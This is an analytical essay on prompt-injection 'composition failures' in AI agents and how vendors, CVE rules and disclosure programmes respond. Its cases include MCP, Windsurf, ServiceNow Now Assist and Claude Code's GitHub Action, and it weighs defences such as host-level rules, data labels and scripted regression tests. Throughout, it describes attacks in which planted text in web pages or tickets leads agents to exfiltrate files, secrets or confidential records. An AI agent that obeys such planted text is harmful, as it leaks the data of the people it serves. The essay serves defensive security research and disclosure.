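Windsurf comes closer to a composition failure. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (bdtechtalks) describes how an attacker's website could lead Windsurf's agent to add a dangerous entry to the configuration file. Windsurf then immediately ran the command in that entry. Reading websites, editing files and starting configured servers are all normal features. The harm came from letting text from a website determine what the editor launched. Even here, Windsurf's developers controlled both the file editing and the launch,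 so they could have required approval before the command ran.

The kits have an unsafe default. They accept any command without requiring the developer to specify its source, so the easiest way to build a configuration screen is also a dangerous one. Blaming each application separately does not explain why so many developers made a similar mistake. Nobody has counted the applications that use the kits safely, so it is not known how often developers make it.

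OX proposed four changes. The kits could launch only servers described in a fixed manifest, block high-risk programs unless the developer allows them, or require the developer to turn on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before building commands from changing input. Server directories could also require signed manifests from developers whose identity they had checked. OX believes a single change of this kind would protect every downstream project.

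Flowise, a tool for building agents, had already restricted its users to certain commands and removed special characters, but OX got around this through an ordinary option of one of the allowed programs. flyingpenguin takes this as proof that developers cannot meet the responsibility Anthropic gives them, which is a fair point. But a list of allowed commands inside the kit could fail in the same way. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's best technical argument is similar, namely that cleaning the input would either break stdio or move the attack one layer down.

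With a fixed manifest, the user picks a server by name and the application looks up the command, so a visitor could not type a command into a web form. Cantina recommends this arrangement. It would not stop an agent that can edit the manifest, and people who write their own local servers would need a way to add them. The dangerous mode is the most modest proposal and probably the easiest to defend. A developer could still switch it on without thinking, but a reviewer would have one clear setting to search for.

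### The comparison with older tools

Ben Hirschberg, whose company also sells security software, wrote the best defence of the MCP design, *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (2026). He accepts that the affected applications had real bugs but objects to calling the launch mechanism itself a flaw. Since about 2015, Jupyter, a program for writing and running code in notebooks, has used configuration files that contain commands. Docker, npm and many code editors do something similar.

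He illustrates the difference with Git, a widely used system for tracking changes to code. Git runs scripts that it finds in a particular folder, and users rely on this. In 2024, researchers reported that a malicious repository could write a script into that folder while a user was copying the repository. That was a vulnerability, with a severity of 9.0. To fix it, Git's developers had to stop outsiders from placing scripts in the folder, but they did not need to abolish scripts.

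By this reasoning, a tool should be judged by how well it protects the route to its command setting. Hirschberg considers direnv, which loads settings for a project folder, the strongest of the tools he compares, because it asks for approval again whenever the file changes. He places MCP in the middle because Claude Desktop and Cursor require a restart and approval for each server. He points out that some development tools run commands from a project without asking.

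The comparison works for Claude Desktop and Cursor, but those hosts provide the approval, not the kit. Agent Zero's web interface had no equivalent approval. The existence of tools with weaker safeguards also doesn't show that MCP is safe enough.

The most serious difficulty, which Hirschberg himself raises, is that the older tools assume a person looks at a configuration file before a program acts on it. An agent can now write the file after reading a malicious web page, and another program can act on it moments later. He concludes that every such tool needs stronger protection and that singling out Anthropic is unfair. But the first conclusion still matters to Anthropic because MCP, unlike Git and Jupyter, was designed for agents.

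### Agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow's software for managing company support requests had a clearer composition failure. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security products for business software, described how a low-privileged user could get help from powerful agents in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI system.

Three settings, all on by default, let Now Assist agents find one another and share work. The language model supports discovery, agents in the same chat channel join the same team, and every published agent is visible to its teammates. If an agent cannot finish a task, an orchestrator looks for a teammate that can. According to AppOmni, most administrators do not know the orchestrator exists.

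Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, placed two ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. This user put instructions in a ticket for any agent that read it.

The administrator later asked the first agent to deal with the ticket. The agent followed the planted text and recruited the record agent, which opened a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the ordinary user's own ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user administrator rights and to send record contents out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the testing.

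Both agents had permission for what they did, because Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of the person who starts the conversation, in this case an administrator. The author of the instructions had almost no privileges, but nothing in the handoff limited the record agent to what that author could see. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, with a second agent in between.

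ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and the company revised its documentation to make the settings clearer. How good that reply was depends on which of the four claims the team was making.

ServiceNow's claim that the behaviour is intended is plausible as a claim about the specification, although the need to clarify the documentation suggests that customers could have misunderstood how the product was meant to behave. It would be much harder to argue that planted text lies outside the threat model, since ServiceNow sells a feature to defend against it.

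It is harder to decide whether the customer configured the exposure. Discovery, grouping and visibility were all defaults. But the attack works only if the record agent can use its tools without a person approving each action. ServiceNow has a system-wide setting that forces this unsupervised mode on agents with mixed tools, but it is off by default. AppOmni does not say which mode the individual tools had on a fresh installation. Testing the attack on a fresh installation would settle the question. If it succeeded, the customer would have done nothing to enable it except publish two of ServiceNow's own agents.

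Planted instructions have no complete fix, which is the vendor's remaining defence, but AppOmni lists several partial fixes, such as putting weak and powerful agents in separate teams and requiring approval before an agent changes records or sends email. ServiceNow could also have left new agents invisible to one another until an administrator connected them. This would be somewhat less convenient for customers, because new agents could not cooperate straight away.

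Better documentation helps an administrator who is about to set up a team of agents, but it leaves agents that customers have already published in their existing groups. Calling the problem a misconfiguration suits both companies, because ServiceNow then has no vulnerability to patch and AppOmni has a reason to sell its monitoring product.

### What vendors say they will accept

A researcher can often predict the vendor's reply from its published policy, if it has one. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

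At most ten of the 264 companies explicitly promised to accept reports of prompt injection. Policies mentioned it 14 times, and 10 of those mentions (71%) put it in scope. Other companies may accept such reports without saying so. Cursor's policy, for example, did not mention AI vulnerabilities, yet Cursor had patched a flaw that let planted text run code.

How a policy names a problem makes a large difference:

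| Problem named in the policy | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The same chain can fit more than one row. Costello's attack was a prompt injection, but it also let one user read another user's confidential ticket. A report that starts with the unauthorised access is more likely to match what vendors have promised to fix. The researcher still has to explain the planted text, because the engineers need it to find the cause.

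Piao and colleagues also collected the reasons that vendors' policies give for excluding AI problems: too little demonstrable impact (eight vendors), expected behaviour (seven), poor reproducibility (five), low risk (four) and the lack of a direct fix (two). These reasons apply to problems ranging from hallucinations to data leaks, so the counts do not show how often vendors reject composition failures. But they suggest that "expected behaviour" is only one obstacle, and that better evidence of harm and success rates would overcome some of the others.

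The study compares written policies rather than decisions on actual reports, and its data end in August 2025. Piao and colleagues recorded that OpenAI at the time sent AI problems to a separate channel without rewards, but its Safety Bug Bounty now pays for some of them.

### A feature that needs limits

The phrase in the study's title comes from Google, which has a reward programme for abuse risks. The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when somebody uses it in an unexpected way. An ordinary vulnerability needs a fix, but an abuse risk is often "inherent to product features", so Google may keep the feature and add protections against exploiting it at scale.

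One of Google's examples is a social app that lets users upload their contacts to find friends. Without a limit on searches, a spammer could use this feature to build a huge database of users. The app can keep this useful feature and prevent most of the harm with a quota. The quota is a simple end-to-end rule, because each search is legitimate and the problem is visible only in the total number of searches.

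Google's rules allow a reward for reporting an inherent risk if the report shows a design or implementation problem that could lead to significant harm. Rewards ran from $100 to $13,337, depending on probability and impact. Google's impact assessment included the number of users at risk, which a CVSS base score leaves out.

For AI products, the programme's rules covered planted instructions that victims could not see and that changed something in their accounts. They also covered instructions planted in a tool whose answers led to decisions directly affecting users. The web-page leak does not fit either description neatly, because it sends out a file without changing the account. It might still have qualified under a general entry for behaviour that clearly met the programme's other criteria, and a researcher would have done well to argue this explicitly.

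### Whether each successful injection is a bug

Michael Bargury, a security researcher who blogs as mbgsec, thinks private reports are the wrong response to most prompt injections. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that blocking one malicious prompt does little for users because researchers often find another the same day. When the vendor announces a fix, customers may believe the agent is safe, although an attacker who takes control of it can still make it do anything it can do for them.

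Bargury prefers to treat malicious prompts like malware. Security companies share information about each new virus publicly so that everyone can defend themselves, rather than reporting it to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. In his view, successful injections demonstrate a trade-off between power and risk that the vendor has chosen. Customers need to see those demonstrations before they can decide whether to accept the trade-off.

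He is right that a blocked sentence is a poor measure of safety. But the malware comparison is limited, because a person usually has to run a virus, while an agent may read a malicious email as part of its normal work. Publishing a working prompt immediately also lets attackers use it before customers have changed their settings. Saying that prompt injection cannot be fixed also discounts partial progress, such as Opus 5's stronger resistance to browser attacks.

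Bargury still sees a place for private disclosure when a vendor has made a risky choice without realising it. He writes that such reports should address the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt. This advice suits composition failures. Costello's report was useful because it explained how default settings let a ticket reach a powerful agent. ServiceNow could have blocked his exact wording and still left that route open.

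### How far "by design" should go

The best case for "by design" starts with the fact that an MCP kit cannot determine whether a command came from an administrator or an anonymous visitor, while the application can. If the kit filtered commands without that information, it would block some legitimate servers and let some attacks through, and developers might drop their own checks because they trusted it. Calling a general-purpose feature a vulnerability would also make security scanners warn every user of the kit, including the many whose commands never change, and teams would waste time on alerts they could not act on.

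Flexibility is another reason for treating the behaviour as intended. According to bdtechtalks, the maintainers want MCP to work with programs they have never heard of, so they avoid strict limits on what developers can build.

However, the vendor chose the default and can change it for everyone, while each customer can protect only its own system. Leaving a check to developers is reasonable when most of them will make it, but similar flaws in product after product are evidence that many will not. Agents weaken the vendor's case further because they remove the person who was supposed to look at a file or approve a request. A design that relied on that person may need another safeguard.

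For the MCP kits, "by design" is a good answer to the claim that the launch code has a bug. It is a weaker reason to refuse a change like OX's dangerous mode, which would keep the feature and make its risky use visible. The reply is less convincing from ServiceNow, because one company supplied the agents, the default grouping and the protection that failed to stop the attack. ServiceNow had far more information about the whole chain than the makers of a general-purpose kit could have.

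A triager who closes a report as intended behaviour should therefore record which claim the decision relies on and who is supposed to prevent the harm. For Cursor, the responsible person would be the user who approves a configuration change, and a researcher could reopen the report by showing that a change took effect without approval. For the MCP kits, it would be the application's developer. If the triager cannot name anyone who has both the information and the access to enforce the rule, the report has exposed a missing control, even if every component is working as intended.

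## Who can fix it, and which fixes hold

Many of the rules that would stop a chain have nobody to enforce them. Zheng and colleagues examined 35 security controls to find who is responsible for each. For each control, they recorded what the protocol's specification requires, whom it makes responsible, and whether the official software kit enforces the control.

The record for the web-page leak is nearly empty. Its rule is that content must not authorise file reads or outgoing transmissions, but the specification contains no such rule and the kit has no mechanism for it. The researchers entered "composition-orphan" instead of an owner.

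The records cover MCP (14), A2A (9), the Agent Client Protocol (7) and the Agent Network Protocol (5). The Agent Network Protocol's check of an agent's identity was the only security-relevant control that had both an owner and working enforcement. That check would not have stopped the leak, because the attacker never posed as another agent. The other enforced controls concern message formats and the opening and closing of sessions.

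Zheng and colleagues count 32 gaps. In 18 of them, a specification assigns responsibility but the software kit provides no mechanism. These gaps are easier to report because a named party could write the missing code. The other 14 include split duties and controls with no owner. No protocol made anyone responsible for the link between components, whether in a chain of MCP servers, a coordinator of A2A agents or a coding agent that uses MCP tools inside an editor.

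The researchers argue that this is why composition failures often survive the normal disclosure process. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not follow any reports through that process to test it. A host's maker can also enforce a rule that no specification contains, but someone who reports that a host lacks the rule has no clause to cite.

### How a combination gets a CVE

A CVE requires some decision about ownership, because an organisation has to issue it and the record has to name at least one affected product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the issuer with the most appropriate scope, often the product's own vendor, the first chance to issue the CVE.

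If the vendor refuses to assign the number, the next step depends on whether the flaw is public. For a public flaw, a refusal or 72 hours of silence passes the decision to a supervising body called a root. If the root finds a vulnerability, it must direct another issuer to assign the number. If the report is private and the vendor sees no vulnerability, the researcher has to start a dispute. A reply of "intended behaviour" therefore has more effect while the report is private.

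CVE issuers count vulnerabilities by asking whether engineers could fix them independently. The conversion server's two bugs in the Snyk demonstration count as separate because either fix works without the other. Conditions that cause harm only together should count as one vulnerability, and an issuer who is unsure should assign one CVE number. The chain that remains after both bugs are fixed would probably get a single CVE, if it got any.

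The programme's definition of a vulnerability is broad enough for a chain, because it includes "a set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one. Three other rules make the outcome harder to predict:

- **Defaults.** Issuers should treat insecure or surprising default settings as vulnerabilities, but not a well-documented change that an authorised user made. The web-page leak needs a user to connect a second server, which helps the host's maker. ServiceNow would have a weaker case, since its agents could recruit each other by default.
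- **Imperfect filters.** Getting past a detection method that everyone knows to be imperfect should not normally count. A report that planted text evaded a filter is therefore weaker than one showing that no control stops a private file from leaving.
- **Shared specifications.** If products are vulnerable because of how they use another product's specification, each gets its own CVE when a safe way to use it exists. If no safe way exists, one CVE covers them all. Issuers should also assign separate numbers when they are unsure, so the separate CVEs in the MCP stdio dispute do not settle who was right.

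The process works well when one supplier owns the whole combination. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) attributes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Action to a "combination" of behaviours. The action took its tool configuration from an outsider's proposed code change, then ran where secrets were available. The flaw has one identifier, CVE-2026-47751, and one fix. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47751*, version 1.0.74 takes the configuration from the project's own branch instead.

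Some dangerous combinations have no patched version to install. Wysopal's *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* gives the example of Strands, an open-source kit for building agents. Its Python version can run a tool directly from the message history an application supplies, without calling the model. The documentation describes this behavior, and AWS tells developers to keep outsiders from influencing that history. A scanner can detect that a company uses Strands, but not whether its application lets outsiders write to the history. Wysopal's company sells application security products, but his point follows from how scanners match advisories to version numbers.

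### One report for several owners

When a flaw affects several suppliers, a coordinator can send all of them the same report, keep it confidential while they work, and arrange a joint publication date. The CERT Coordination Center runs a platform called VINCE for this purpose. Carnegie Mellon University, which hosts the center, compares VINCE to a newer system for AI flaws.

That system grew out of a 2025 proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes the proposal's three parts: a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would send each report to affected parties across the supply chain, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025).

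Uptake has been slow. More than a year later, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI, an open-source system that turns one form into a report for many recipients. When it launched in July, it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. According to Carnegie Mellon, a recipient can then fix the flaw itself or coordinate a response among the affected vendors.

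The proposal was designed mainly for "transferable" flaws, where the same weakness appears in many AI systems. Each supplier then has its own copy to fix, and the coordinator mostly has to make sure that they all know about it. When told about a composition failure such as the web-page leak, the host's maker, the model's developer and both server maintainers could all truthfully reply that their part works as designed. The coordinator would also have to get them to agree on the missing rule and on who will enforce it.

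A shared report would still help, because once the server's maintainer had explained there why the server cannot enforce the rule, the host's maker could not easily refer the researcher to that maintainer.

### Four places to stop one leak

An engineer could stop the web-page leak at the fetch tool, the file tool, the host or the consent prompt.

| Place and fix | What it stops | What it leaves open | Useful work it blocks | Who must ship it |
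|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch tool: contact only approved sites | Sending the file to the attacker's own server | Approved sites where outsiders can collect data, and other tools that can send | Reading any site not on the list | The fetching server's maintainer |
| File tool: open only one folder | Theft of anything outside that folder | Every document inside it, and other tools that read files | Converting files kept elsewhere | The conversion server's maintainer |
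| Host: refuse to send once the run contains both untrusted content and private data | The leak through any tool that the host controls and labels correctly | Tools with wrong labels, and tools that send data without going through the host | Reading a supplier's page, then emailing that supplier a confidential order | The host's maker |
| Consent prompt: ask before sending, and show the file and destination | The leak, if the user reads the prompt and refuses | Hurried approvals and jobs that run unattended | Nothing outright, but it interrupts the user | The host's maker, who also relies on the user |

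Fixes in a single tool are the quickest to ship but the easiest to get around. Microsoft found an example in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which removed secrets from the environment when the agent ran commands. The file-reading tool lacked this protection, so the agent could still read the workflow's Anthropic API key. A maintainer who tested only the command tool would have missed this gap.

The host is the best place for the main rule because the page, the file and the outgoing request all pass through it. Like the budgets in ChainCaps, this rule depends on accurate descriptions of other people's tools.

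The host and consent fixes also work better together than separately. Instead of prompting the user for every call, the host can prompt only when a run with both kinds of content is about to send something, and name the specific file and destination. In an automated job with nobody watching, the host should refuse to send. This arrangement would let the confidential order reach the supplier after one click, but it would not protect a user who approves without reading.

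A customer whose host lacks such a rule can still restrict the host from outside. Wysopal describes an internal test at Roblox in which a hidden instruction led Claude Code to upload credentials to a public repository. Security software on the machine recorded the upload as a normal program making a normal network request. Roblox responded with sandboxes, a gateway between users and models, and network controls that can cut off access to production systems. These measures limit what a compromised agent can reach, but they are a lot of work for a small company.

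### A fixed check before a privileged action

A stronger design has ordinary code, rather than the model, check whether a specific task may use a specific resource before a sensitive action. joe-b-security demonstrates this on the refund leak, in which a support agent passed a customer's details to an attacker. The method is relationship-based access control, which Google described in a 2019 paper on its Zanzibar system.

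1. The code records that the support task may read its own results.
2. The support agent delegates the investigation. The code creates a second task that may read the customer database and write to a separate results store. Delegating the work gives the support task no right to read what comes back.
3. The operations agent looks up the customer and writes its note. The code allows both actions.
4. The support agent tries to read the note. The code searches for a recorded link that makes the support task a reader of that store, finds none and refuses.
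5. The support agent sends a generic reply. The planted instruction is still in the ticket, but the agent has no personal details to include.

A role-based check would have allowed step 4, but the new check also depends on whose results they are. The checking engine is only about 90 lines of Python.

The check stops the support agent from reading the customer's address, but it also stops the agent from learning from the note whether the refund was approved. joe-b-security accepts that most real systems need some information to come back. One remedy is a redacted summary that contains the decision without the personal details, but this requires somebody to classify the data when the operations agent writes it. joe-b-security considers deciding which links to record the hardest part of adopting the method.

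The links must also come from a trustworthy source. In the web-page leak, the host could record from the user's request that the task needs one page and no files. If a model chose the permissions after reading the page, the attacker could write a request for file access into the page.

Several products have failed to make an even more basic check of where a tool instruction came from. Wysopal describes research called CoreBreak, presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, in which agent software accepted a tool instruction because it had the right format. In some cases the model had never run. The fixes required evidence that a real model response, or another trusted source, had authorised the instruction.

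Such evidence is useful, but it would not stop the web-page leak, because the model did request every call in that case. The host would also need to know whether the request carried out the user's instructions or the page's.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control answers a different question from the fixed check. Instead of asking whether a task may open a file, it asks where the file's contents may go afterwards. In the web-page leak, it would work like this:

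1. The host fetches the page and labels its text as untrusted.
2. The agent opens the private file. The host labels the contents as private, with the user's screen as their only permitted destination.
3. The model writes a web request that includes part of the file. The request inherits the labels of everything that went into it.
4. Before sending the request, the host compares its destination with the labels. The address is not the user's screen, so the host blocks the call.
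5. The agent displays its summary of the page, which the labels permit.

The model may still obey the attacker in step 3. The protection does not depend on detecting the planted text, so rewording that text does not help the attacker.

It is hard to determine what went into a request. If the host cannot trace this, it has to apply every label to everything the model writes next, which is why ChainCaps wrongly blocked so many of the harder legitimate tasks.

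Two designs from 2025 reduce this problem by keeping untrusted content away from the model that chooses the actions. In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, one model writes a short program from the user's request before any untrusted text arrives. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from that text. Microsoft's FIDES can store a tool's result under a name, so that the planning model works with the name instead of the contents. These designs make agents less flexible. If a user asks an agent to follow the set-up instructions on a web page, the next actions depend on the page, so a plan written beforehand cannot include them.

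Fixed checks and data labels are much easier to test than a fix that uses a model to judge the plan, as the Compositional Intent Verifier does. Given the same permissions and labels, the code makes the same decision every time.

### Three patches and three ways round

*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. Meged tested Anthropic's own repository with the default settings, so Anthropic could not attribute the failures to a customer's configuration.

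The action had 23 checks for dangerous commands, but they let through an input that a later program treated as more than harmless text. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command line. Meged still got secrets out, first with read commands that needed no approval and eventually through a website that Claude Code had approved in advance.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains the last problem. The fetch tool's list of approved sites covered the entire website, including pages that outsiders control, so the agent could contact those pages without a permission prompt. The affected versions run from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, so this route was probably open while Anthropic was closing the earlier ones.

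Each patch was a reasonable response to the latest report, but the fixes needed to ensure that a stranger's text could not cause the job's secrets to leak. Testing for that would have meant trying every way the secrets could get out, which might have revealed the route through the approved website before Meged found it.

Customers would also have had trouble following these repairs. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned the CVE. The CVE rules allow an issuer to treat whatever an incomplete fix leaves behind as a new vulnerability or to keep it under an existing number.

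Google and OpenAI made larger structural changes after Meged's reports on their coding agents. In OpenAI's workflow, two stages shared a workspace, and instructions that a stranger left there during the less privileged stage became trusted input for the more privileged one. OpenAI put the stages in isolated jobs. Google changed how its agent decides what to trust when nobody is present to approve its actions, even though this broke some existing set-ups.

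Removing a handoff is more promising than filtering what passes through it, because rewording an attack may get it past a filter but won't help if the handoff is gone. But neither Witts nor Underhill reports a later attempt to get past these two repairs, so it is too early to say that they hold. OpenAI's change also protected its own repository first, and Meged's team warned that other organisations with similar multi-stage workflows might still be vulnerable.

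### When a repair passes the wrong test

AI agents increasingly write the repairs too, and they often miss rules that depend on earlier events. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 353 artificial code projects with planted vulnerabilities. The agents had to find and fix every vulnerability in a project without breaking the software, and hidden tests then ran attacks against the repaired code. The best combination of model and agent software succeeded on 28.3% of the projects.

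The researchers sorted 253 failed repairs by their main cause:

| Main cause | Failed repairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent protected some affected code but missed the rest | 96 | 37.9% |
| It misdiagnosed the flaw or changed the wrong code | 58 | 22.9% |
| It missed a rule about permissions, allowed values or earlier events | 52 | 20.6% |
| It broke something that had worked | 24 | 9.5% |
| Other or unclear | 23 | 9.1% |

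Some of the 52 repairs handled single requests correctly but failed over a sequence. At most a fifth of the repairs failed this way, because the category also includes simpler mistakes, such as accepting a number that is too large. The largest category, repairs that protect one function but miss another, may matter just as much for fixes to agent chains. Anthropic similarly protected commands but not file reading.

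One recorded repair, by Claude Opus 4.8, shows how a test can mislead its author. The software controlled a device setting, and every change had to include the current version number and a code meant to be used only once. The agent strengthened other checks but did not stop people from reusing the code. It then tested its work by sending the same change twice. The software rejected the second one, which made the repair look complete.

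That looked like success, but the software had rejected the change because of an outdated version number. When the researchers reused the code with the current version number, the software accepted it and changed the setting from 22 to 99. The agent's test could not detect the missing check because an unrelated check always failed first.

Hidden tests can also miss incomplete repairs. Of 100 repairs that passed them, a human expert judged eight to be incomplete. The projects were synthetic software, not chains of agents with several owners, and newer models would probably score higher. But a human engineer could easily make the same mistake as in the device example when testing a fix for the web-page leak. If the file never leaves, the new control may have worked, or the model may have ignored the page during that test.

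### A test that reruns the whole chain

A good regression test for the leak removes that uncertainty by replacing the model with a script. The script always follows the planted text and makes all three calls, much as AgentThread's replays do. The engineer puts a unique fake secret in the private file and checks whether it reaches a test server.

| Run | Set-up | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with the fix on | The script fetches the page, reads the file and tries to send it | The secret does not arrive |
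| Attack with the fix off | The same calls, with only the new control disabled | The secret arrives |
| Another way out | The script tries every other connected tool that can send data | The secret does not arrive |
| Ordinary work | A user asks the agent to send a private file, with no untrusted page involved | The file arrives |
| Live model | The real model performs the original task many times | The secret does not arrive |

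The run with the fix off prevents the mistake in the device example. If the secret fails to arrive in that run, something else is blocking the chain, and the other results don't show whether the fix works. Anthropic needed the run that tries other tools for its successive patches. Without the ordinary task, an engineer could pass the test by disabling all of the agent's network access.

The scripted runs produce a clear result in seconds, so a vendor can repeat them after every change to the host, a server, a tool description or a default permission. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue for tests that engineers can regenerate from the specification, because protocols and software development kits change too quickly for a single audit to stay accurate.

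The live runs mainly show whether a new model or system prompt makes the agent more likely to attempt the leak. They are a poor way to prove that a fix works, because a chain that still succeeds occasionally can fail many times in a row.

No single supplier can run this test for every customer. The host's maker can test the tools it ships, and a server's maintainer can test the server with a few popular hosts, but a customer who connects an unusual server creates a combination that neither has tested. The host's maker could ship the scripted test with the product and have it run whenever a customer adds a server or an existing server changes its tools. The host could block the new combination from sending anything out until it passes the test.
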